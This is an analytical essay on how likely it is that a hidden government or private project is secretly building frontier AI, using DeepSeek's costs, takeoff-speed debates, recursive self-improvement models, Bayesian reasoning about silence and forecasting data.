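People also misread a published number. The DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report gave a total of 2.788 million chip-hours of training, which would cost $5.6 million at $2 an hour. The report stated that this covered only the final training run, not the earlier experiments. SemiAnalysis estimated that High-Flyer and DeepSeek had spent $1.6 billion on servers. Readers who mistook $5.6 million for the cost of the whole project thought a small start-up could now compete at the frontier.

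CSIS argues that DeepSeek's performance and costs were in line with existing trends, and that only its nationality was surprising. It cites Epoch's estimate that better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third each year. Epoch's data on individual models do not fit that trend very neatly. DeepSeek's V3 used about 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP, an eighth of the estimate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out six months earlier and has a similar score in Epoch's data. The trend predicts a reduction of less than half over six months. But the estimate for Sonnet is speculative and developers differ widely in efficiency, so this is only weak evidence that DeepSeek was ahead of the trend.

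DeepSeek may also have trained its models on the output of its rivals' models, a technique called distillation. OpenAI said it was reviewing signs that DeepSeek had done this with OpenAI's models, and early DeepSeek models often identified themselves as ChatGPT. A project can use distillation to catch up cheaply, but it needs another method to pull ahead of the model it is copying.

Outsiders could not establish how many chips DeepSeek had, or whether these included banned H100s. But the project's existence and most of its achievements were public, so R1 hardly counts as a surprise release for informed outsiders. The stock market's reaction suggests that few people had been paying attention, so a similar shock in the future would not, by itself, be a reason to think that someone had been hiding a system.

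### Would a slightly worse version come first?

The calculations so far assume that AI improves fairly smoothly, which Yudkowsky and Christiano have long argued about. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), Christiano argued that before anyone builds an extremely capable AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one. That version is usually easier to make and already worth a lot of money, so people who are trying hard should reach it earlier. If he is right, a hidden project would have rivals close behind it, and outsiders would have seen systems nearly as good as its own.

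Yudkowsky expects more abrupt gains. He points out that human brains are only a few times larger than chimpanzee brains and have a similar basic design, yet only humans have travelled to the Moon. He also compares AI to a nuclear reactor, where adding slightly more uranium to a pile can be enough to start a self-sustaining chain reaction. If a key AI ability has a similar threshold, a system just below it may look too unimpressive to attract competitors, and the group that crosses it could be far ahead almost at once.

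In a 2022 post, *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano recorded his and Yudkowsky's estimates of the chance that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Yudkowsky gave at least 16 per cent and Christiano less than 8. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold standard in July 2025, which favours Yudkowsky's forecast by a factor of about two. Gold came sooner than Christiano expected, but it followed a slightly weaker result from Google DeepMind, which had reached silver in 2024, one point short of gold.

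Both have some historical support. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* examined 38 technological trends and measured each sudden jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. It found ten events that clearly produced jumps of more than a century, and another 53 jumps that were smaller or less certain. About a third of the trends had at least one of the ten big jumps.

That proportion is too high for technology in general because AI Impacts looked specifically for likely jumps. Even with this bias, large jumps occurred only about once per thousand years of each trend. Large jumps do happen, but a forecaster needs a specific reason to expect one in a given technology within the next few years.

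The jumps also differed in how secret they were. At least two of the big ones, the atomic bomb and the intercontinental missile, came from secret government programmes. Another, the *Great Eastern*, was a steamship much larger than any before it and impossible to hide. Isambard Kingdom Brunel's workers built it on the bank of the Thames in full view of London. The ship needed unusual ambition and spending more than a new scientific principle, so it is the closest of the three to an engineering-only advance.

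### When AI does the research

A hidden project has its best chance of getting far ahead of its rivals if AI does its research, and this does not require a sudden jump. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, considers an AI that can do all the work of an AI research team. The chips that trained it could run a huge number of copies. The copies would improve the software, which would let the same chips run more or better copies, and so on.

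Whether this loop speeds up depends on how quickly improvements get harder to find. Forethought gives the example of one AI that writes one research paper a month. Two papers are enough to double the software's efficiency, after which the same chips can run two AIs. If the next doubling needs six papers, the two AIs take three months to write them, and the doubling after that takes four and a half months, so progress slows down. If the second doubling needs only three papers, it takes a month and a half, and later doublings come faster still. Progress in this second case becomes infinite after eight months in the model, although physical limits would stop a real system long before that.

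Forethought uses *r* for the number of times software efficiency doubles each time total research effort doubles. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1. The best estimate for image recognition is 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Estimates for other software run from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. These figures suggest that acceleration is possible, but they come from human researchers working with growing amounts of hardware, whereas copies of an AI sharing a fixed number of chips might run out of computing power for experiments.

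A short head start could become very large in this model. Forethought estimates that software efficiency now doubles about every six months, and in its worked example the first doubling after full automation takes one month. Suppose one project automates its research four months before anyone else, the same length of time by which closed models have recently led open ones:

| *r* | Doublings during the four months | Time for the same progress at today's speed |
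|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 3 | About a year and a half |
| 1.0 | 4 | Two years |
| 1.4 | 6 | About three years |

Even with *r* below 1, the project makes a year and a half of progress in the four months. Over such a short period, the speed of the first doubling matters at least as much as whether progress accelerates afterwards. Forethought gives the doubling time of a month or two only as a ballpark figure.

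Better software is also only part of AI progress. Epoch estimates that software improves threefold a year while training compute grows 4.6-fold, so software supplies about 42 per cent of the combined growth on a logarithmic scale. If AI researchers tripled the speed of software progress and chip supply grew as before, overall progress would be about 1.8 times as fast. Over six months, that would produce a lead of roughly 6 ECI points instead of the 14.5 in the earlier table. To triple the speed of overall progress, the AI researchers would have to make software improve nearly six times as fast as it does now.

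The best public estimate from 2026 suggests that the feedback was not yet strong enough to sustain itself. In Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, the condition for a self-sustaining acceleration is

*a* + (*b* × *c*) > 1.

Here *a* is the percentage by which new discoveries speed up when existing methods improve by 1 per cent, *b* is the effect of more capable AI on the speed of discovery, and *c* is the effect of better methods on AI capability. In most industries *a* is well below 1 because good ideas become harder to find, so the feedback loop through AI has to make up the difference.

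They calculate from existing data that the condition holds if each extra ECI point makes AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. They roughly estimate that the actual effect since coding agents arrived is 9 per cent, and it seems to be rising. Two of the paper's economists call the calibration "very loose" in a note (METR, 2026) and say they cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

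A feedback of 9 per cent per point would still help a project that was already ahead. If its private model were 7 points better than anything its rivals could use, its research would be about 1.8 times as productive by this estimate (1.09^7). Further improvements would be harder to find, which would offset some of this advantage, and a shortage of chips for experiments could offset more. The lead might grow, but the project would need to keep finding other sources of progress to get years ahead.

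Outsiders might not notice when an AI system crosses the threshold. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the strength of the feedback with the growing difficulty of research, much as epidemiologists ask whether each infected person infects more than one other. A system can cross the threshold while its progress still looks ordinary, because the effects take several rounds of development to build up. Fast progress can also have other causes, such as a large purchase of chips, so the public record of new models is a poor guide to whether a system has crossed the threshold.

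Others expect the loop to weaken considerably. *Lossy self-improvement*, an essay in the Interconnects newsletter, argues that AI will become central to AI research but that progress will stay closer to linear than exponential, because AI agents increasingly repeat each other's work as their numbers grow. Cunningham and colleagues raise the possibility that AI may get much better at improving AI while improving less at everything else. A hidden project could then have a large lead on its internal research tests but release a product that seemed only somewhat better than its competitors'.

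The feedback would also help some kinds of hidden project much more than others. Forethought estimates that the chips needed to train a frontier model in 2025 could run hundreds of thousands of copies of it. A private group with a hundredth of those chips could run a hundredth as many copies, and would have far less computing power for their experiments. If the group automated its research first, it would need to build a large lead before one of the large companies did the same.

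## How a forecaster should count projects that cannot be seen

People who make the secret-project argument often conclude that some group "may already be far along". That claim is hard to use without a probability, because almost anything that nobody has ruled out may be true. Assigning a probability requires estimates of how often groups start such projects, how long each one stays hidden, and how many succeed. Premise 3, that some group has the money and the motive to try in secret, affects how often they start.

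### From starts to projects under way

When conditions are steady, the average number of hidden projects equals the rate at which they start multiplied by the average time each stays hidden. Similarly, if 30 customers enter a shop every hour and each stays ten minutes, there are five in the shop on average.

If three groups per decade start an undisclosed project and each project stays hidden for two years, an average of 0.6 hidden projects are under way at any time (0.3 starts per year × 2 years). Both inputs are illustrative, because nobody has measured them. If the starts are independent and random, the chance that at least one project is under way is 1 − e^(−0.6), or 45 per cent. This is lower than 60 per cent because two or more projects would sometimes run at once.

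A project that is under way may not be far along, and it may never work. Suppose that one project in ten eventually produces a system well ahead of anything public, and that "far along" means the last six months before the project comes to light. The average number of successful projects at that stage is 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.015, so the chance that one exists today is about 1.5 per cent. Other inputs give very different answers:

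| Starts per decade | Years hidden | Average number under way | Chance of at least one | Chance of a successful one in its last six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 10% | 0.5% |
| 3 | 2 | 0.6 | 45% | 1.5% |
| 10 | 3 | 3 | 95% | 5% |

Even a forecaster who is nearly certain that somebody is trying can therefore consider it unlikely that anybody is about to succeed.

Secret projects have probably not started at a steady rate. If projects stay hidden for two years, only those started in the last two years count towards the current total. Far more money has gone into AI since ChatGPT than before it, so an average over the past decade may be too low. Projects that stay hidden longer also make up a larger share of those hidden now than of those started. For example, if projects started at a steady rate, and half stayed hidden for one year and half for three, three quarters of those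 hidden at any moment would be three-year projects.

### Money is easier to find than a motive

Many companies, investment funds and rich individuals could afford the $300 million that 10,000 H100s cost, but fewer have a reason to build a frontier model in secret. A private group needs investors and good researchers, and both are easier to attract if people have heard of it.

Safe Superintelligence, which the former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, shows that investors will fund a company that keeps its results secret. Its founders said that their first product would be a safe superintelligence, and by April 2025 they had raised about $3 billion. Outsiders do not know how far the company has got, but its founders announced its existence and purpose on the first day.

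A trading firm has a better motive for complete secrecy, since it can profit from a model without having any customers. Yet High-Flyer, the trading firm that owned DeepSeek, was open about its aims and methods. We can't infer from one firm's choice how others would behave, but both of these groups had the money to work unnoticed and chose not to. For wholly unknown private projects at this scale, one start per decade seems a more reasonable guess than ten.

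### What silence is evidence of

Nobody has publicly exposed a private group secretly building a frontier model. How much this should lower a forecaster's estimate depends on how likely outsiders would have been to miss one. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives

P(project | silence) = p × m / (p × m + 1 − p),

where *p* is the probability before considering the silence and *m* is the chance that an existing project would have escaped notice. This version assumes that there would certainly be silence if no project existed.

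A forecaster might start with a 5 per cent probability that a hidden project exists, then find no sign of one. If a large project has a 20 per cent chance of escaping notice, the probability that one exists falls to 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.95), or about 1 per cent. If a small project has a 90 per cent chance of escaping notice, the probability falls only to 0.045 / (0.045 + 0.95), or about 4.5 per cent. Finding no sign is therefore good evidence against large hidden projects but almost no evidence against small ones. The boundary between large and small is roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, where satellite detection starts to work.

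Applying the formula again for every year of silence would be a mistake. Suppose that a fifth of large projects have excellent cover and that outsiders find all the others within a year. The first silent year lowers the estimate from 5 to 1 per cent. A second silent year does not lower it further, because any project still hidden must have excellent cover.

A lack of public evidence for a project is also a weaker sign that none exists when few people are looking. *China's Cognitive AI Research*, from the Washington research centre CSET, concludes that the United States and its allies cannot yet gather detailed enough information about Chinese AI to support rational policy. The study was itself a one-off effort to show that such tracking is possible. If a large Chinese project had a 60 per cent chance of escaping public notice, a lack of evidence would lower a prior of 5 per cent to about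 3 per cent, compared with about 1 per cent if that chance were 20 per cent.

### Can anything count against the argument?

No search could refute the broadest claim about secret projects, that some group somewhere is working on something, because there is always another place to look. Someone who believes this claim can treat any evidence of a project as confirmation and a lack of evidence as a sign that the project is well hidden.

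If a discovery would raise the estimated probability that a secret project exists, then under Bayes' rule silence has to lower it. In the example of the large project, there is a 4 per cent chance of a discovery, which would raise the estimate to 100 per cent, and a 96 per cent chance of silence, which would lower it to about 1 per cent. Weighted by their chances, the two estimates average to the original 5 per cent.

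Narrower claims can fail. "A private group has more than 100,000 H100-equivalents and will reveal a system before 2029" specifies a size and a deadline, so outsiders can look for the chips and wait for the date. Several kinds of observation would support such a claim, but all of them have other possible explanations:

| Observation | How a hidden project would cause it | What else could cause it |
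|---|---|---|
| Large chip purchases with no known use | The group needs hardware for training | Smuggling, resale or ordinary research |
| Good researchers who stop publishing and join no known employer | The group has hired them | Retirement, or a new company that has not announced itself |
| Profits that nobody can explain | The group trades with its own model | A better trading method that is not general AI |
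| Results that no known system could produce | The group tests or uses its model in public | An unreleased model at a well-known company |

A sign is stronger evidence of a hidden project if it rarely appears when no project exists. Suppose half of all hidden projects would lead to a suspicious chip purchase, but there is also a 20 per cent chance of seeing one if no project exists. One such purchase then raises a 5 per cent estimate that a project exists to about 12 per cent. A result beyond any known system might have only a 0.5 per cent chance of appearing without a project. If half of all hidden projects would produce such a result, seeing one raises the same 5 per cent estimate to about 84 per cent.

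Some suspicious purchases come to light. In March 2026, Reuters reported that Chinese universities with military links had bought servers containing restricted AI chips. Universities have many uses for such servers, so the purchases alone are weak evidence of a secret frontier project. Researchers who stop publishing are a weaker sign than missing physics papers were for Flyorov, because leading AI companies now routinely keep much of their work unpublished.

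Unexplained profits have been an even less reliable sign of general AI. The Medallion fund of Renaissance Technologies, an American trading firm, earned about 66 per cent a year before fees between 1988 and 2018. Outsiders still don't know exactly how, but they don't need human-level AI to explain it. The fund does show that a firm can keep a profitable technical method secret for decades.

A large hidden project would be less likely if investigators traced most of the roughly one million chips still unaccounted for, or found that the missing researchers all work for known companies. A forecaster should also think long leads less likely if companies keep revealing past systems that were months, but never years, ahead of the public ones.

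Forecasters have tried to settle claims about secret projects by setting deadlines. In April 2020, Barnett (2020) opened the question *When will OpenAI unveil their secret AI project?* on the forecasting site Metaculus, and 90 forecasters answered it. Their median answer was 11 June 2021, with half of the probability between late March and mid-September of that year. The question resolved as "Ambiguous" in May 2022. OpenAI had released GPT-3 and several other new systems in the meantime, and it is hard to recognise a project's release if nobody outside knew what the project was.

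A later rumour held that a laboratory already had AGI. In Manifold's *Will it be public knowledge by EOY 2025*, people bet play money on whether it would emerge by the end of 2025 that a major laboratory had believed it had AGI before October 2023. At one point the traders gave this a 5 per cent chance. That figure covers both the belief and its disclosure, so if such a belief had an even chance of coming out by the deadline, the chance that a laboratory had held it would be about 10 per cent. The rumour could still be true if nothing emerged by then. One trader bet on "yes" partly because some people already considered GPT to be AGI, so even a revelation might not have shown much about whether the laboratory really had AGI.

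### How likely is a government project?

States have money and motive, and forecasters have studied them more carefully than private groups. In *The US Government's Role in Advanced AI Development*, Anderson-Samways and Delaney describe a workshop about AIR-10, a system that would let a team research AI algorithms ten times as fast as a team without modern AI. They asked participants to assume that AIR-10 is first developed in the United States by the end of 2035, and to estimate the chance that a government-led project develops it. A project counts as government-led only if the government decides when development starts and stops and acquires the finished model.

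Eleven of the 26 people invited took part. Six were professional forecasters, and five were experts on American AI policy with experience in places such as the Department of Defense, the CIA and a national laboratory. The three-hour online meeting followed the IDEA protocol ("Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate"). Participants first made private estimates, then saw one another's numbers and reasons under pseudonyms, looked at historical data, discussed their disagreements and revised their answers, without having to agree with the group.

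The average of their median estimates was 34 per cent, with an average 90 per cent interval of 11 to 61. The forecasters averaged 28 per cent and the policy experts 40. Anderson-Samways and Delaney also broke the total down by type of project:

| Type of government-led project | Average estimate |
|---|---|
| Consortium of two or more laboratories | 14% |
| One private contractor | 9% |
| Government laboratory | 4% |
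| Company nationalised during the project | 4% |
| Company legally compelled to do the work | 3% |

Participants who thought a government project was likely mostly cited national security, especially the fear that China might catch up. Those who doubted it said the government would rather let companies lead, might move too slowly if AIR-10 came within a few years, and had laboratories that were far behind in talent and compute. Three expected the government to acquire a system only after a company had finished one, which would not count.

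The historical data covered 35 American technologies in five overlapping groups. The government led 78 per cent of the megaprojects but only 23 per cent of the AI developments. Weighting the groups equally gives 59 per cent, well above the participants' average estimate. The 59 per cent figure deserves some scepticism because the list leaves out failed government projects and any that are still secret. Most participants raised their estimates slightly after seeing the data, and their initial answers closely predicted their final ones.

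The 34 per cent includes government-led projects as public as the Apollo programme, so it is not the probability of a secret project. Participants gave a 46 per cent chance that the military or an intelligence agency would control a successful government project, so the chance that the successful project is one of these is about 16 per cent. If half of these would stay secret until the system worked, and there is a 60 per cent chance that somebody develops AIR-10 in the United States by 2035, the chance of a successful secret project by then is about 5 per cent. If the finishing dates are spread evenly over the nine years to the end of 2035 and each project stays hidden for two years, the chance that such a project is already under way is about 1 per cent. The last few inputs are guesses, and a secret project that came second would add to the total.

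Metaculus forecasters had put the chance of a government project developing "transformative AI" at 13 per cent, well below the workshop's 34 per cent. The two figures are not directly comparable because they concern different systems and define a government project differently. But the gap between them is no larger than the spread of the workshop's own estimates, which is another reason not to treat 34 per cent as precise.

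A large consortium would also be hard to hide because it would involve people from rival companies. A single contractor or a government laboratory could keep a secret more easily, but the participants thought these arrangements less likely.

### The case of Beijing Military City

Some of China's interest in AGI is public. In January 2025, *PLA Daily*, the newspaper of the Chinese armed forces, printed a full-page article on how AGI might change war. *PLA Daily translation* (2026), a post introducing the article to English readers, says that China's AI laboratories want some form of AGI but know they are severely short of resources. It warns that Americans could escalate unnecessarily if they overestimate China's ambitions and could be caught off guard if they underestimate them. CSET's *Wuhan's AI Development* describes the city's large computing centres and AGI initiatives, which CSET's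 researchers could follow without access to state secrets.

Joe Webster, a senior fellow at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, makes a more speculative claim in *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program*. He suggests that a military site southwest of Beijing could hide a data centre for training AGI. He points out that the site covers about 1,500 acres, that its military purpose justifies heavy security, and that workers appear to be building underground. He adds that nearby Qinglong Lake could cool the chips and partly mask their heat.

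Webster also reports that a preliminary, non-specialist check found no public evidence of large-scale AI computing at the site. He adds that a government committed to a covert programme would try to hide the evidence. He is right, and this makes the lack of evidence less informative, but it doesn't make the programme any more likely.

His observations fit an ordinary military explanation equally well. Al Jazeera's Arabic report *A Military City near Beijing* (2026) describes satellite images that show concrete buildings still going up in early 2026 and fewer cranes by April. It cites a *Financial Times* investigation from January 2025, in which Dennis Wilder, a former head of China analysis at the CIA, said the deep excavations and tunnels would hold bunkers to protect China's leaders in a nuclear war. A command bunker would also need a big site, guards and underground rooms. Seeing a feature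 that is equally likely with or without a data centre should not change the forecaster's estimate.

The size of the site is weaker evidence than Webster suggests. He says it is far larger than Meta's planned campus in Richland Parish, Louisiana, which he puts at 92 acres. But that is roughly the floor area of the planned buildings, four million square feet, and the land covers more than 2,000 acres. A site can also be far larger than chips alone would explain, since a building for 10,000 H100s needs only about half an acre.

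Better evidence would be a power supply much larger than a command centre needs, or deliveries of chips. The lake's temperature might also be evidence. A cluster of 100,000 H100s gives off about 100 MW of heat, which is 100 watts per square metre when spread over a lake of one square kilometre. That is enough to warm the water by perhaps a few degrees. Infrared satellites might detect this, and the lake would be slow to freeze in winter. Without such signs, Webster's suggestion identifies a place where a project could be but gives little reason to think one is there.

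### Existence dates and announcement dates

A forecast may refer to the date when a system exists or the date when the public hears about it. For a secret project, these differ by how long the system is kept secret. Metaculus uses the later date in its main question on general AI, which covers the first system that somebody has "devised, tested, and publicly announced". Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* copies the Metaculus criteria, so a laboratory could keep such a system secret for a year and both questions would stay open.

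In the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, the fictional leading company has an AI that outperforms the best human programmers in March 2027 and announces in July that it has achieved AGI. The accompanying forecast estimated when the leading company would have such a programming system internally. Comparing that date with a Metaculus median means comparing different events as well as different systems. The workshop on AIR-10 also asked about development, not announcement.

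The Metaculus question's median was September 2032 in a copy saved in March 2026 by Longterm Wiki, an online reference site. By late July, the median was October 2032. Subtracting Kokotajlo's holding period of three to nine months from the October date gives a median date of between January and July 2032 for when the system first exists. This range is approximate because companies might hold such a system longer than they have held past models.

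The adjustment for a holding period is small compared with the uncertainty about the arrival date. In an older copy of Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), a question about a system less capable than AGI, the median was 14 October 2026 and the middle half of the forecasts ran from September 2025 to May 2029. By July 2026 the median had moved to August 2028. That 22-month shift is more than twice the longest holding period Kokotajlo suggests. The holding period therefore can't explain most disagreements about when AGI will arrive. Definitions and assumptions about progress probably matter more.

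The chance that a finished system is hidden today depends heavily on the holding period. If every developer announces its system six months after finishing it, any system hidden now will come out within the next six months. A forecaster who sees a 6 per cent chance of an announcement over the next year, spread evenly, should therefore put the chance that the system already exists at about 3 per cent. With a holding period of one year, the figure is 6 per cent. This calculation leaves out any system that an intelligence agency never planned to announce, so the forecaster has to estimate that chance separately.
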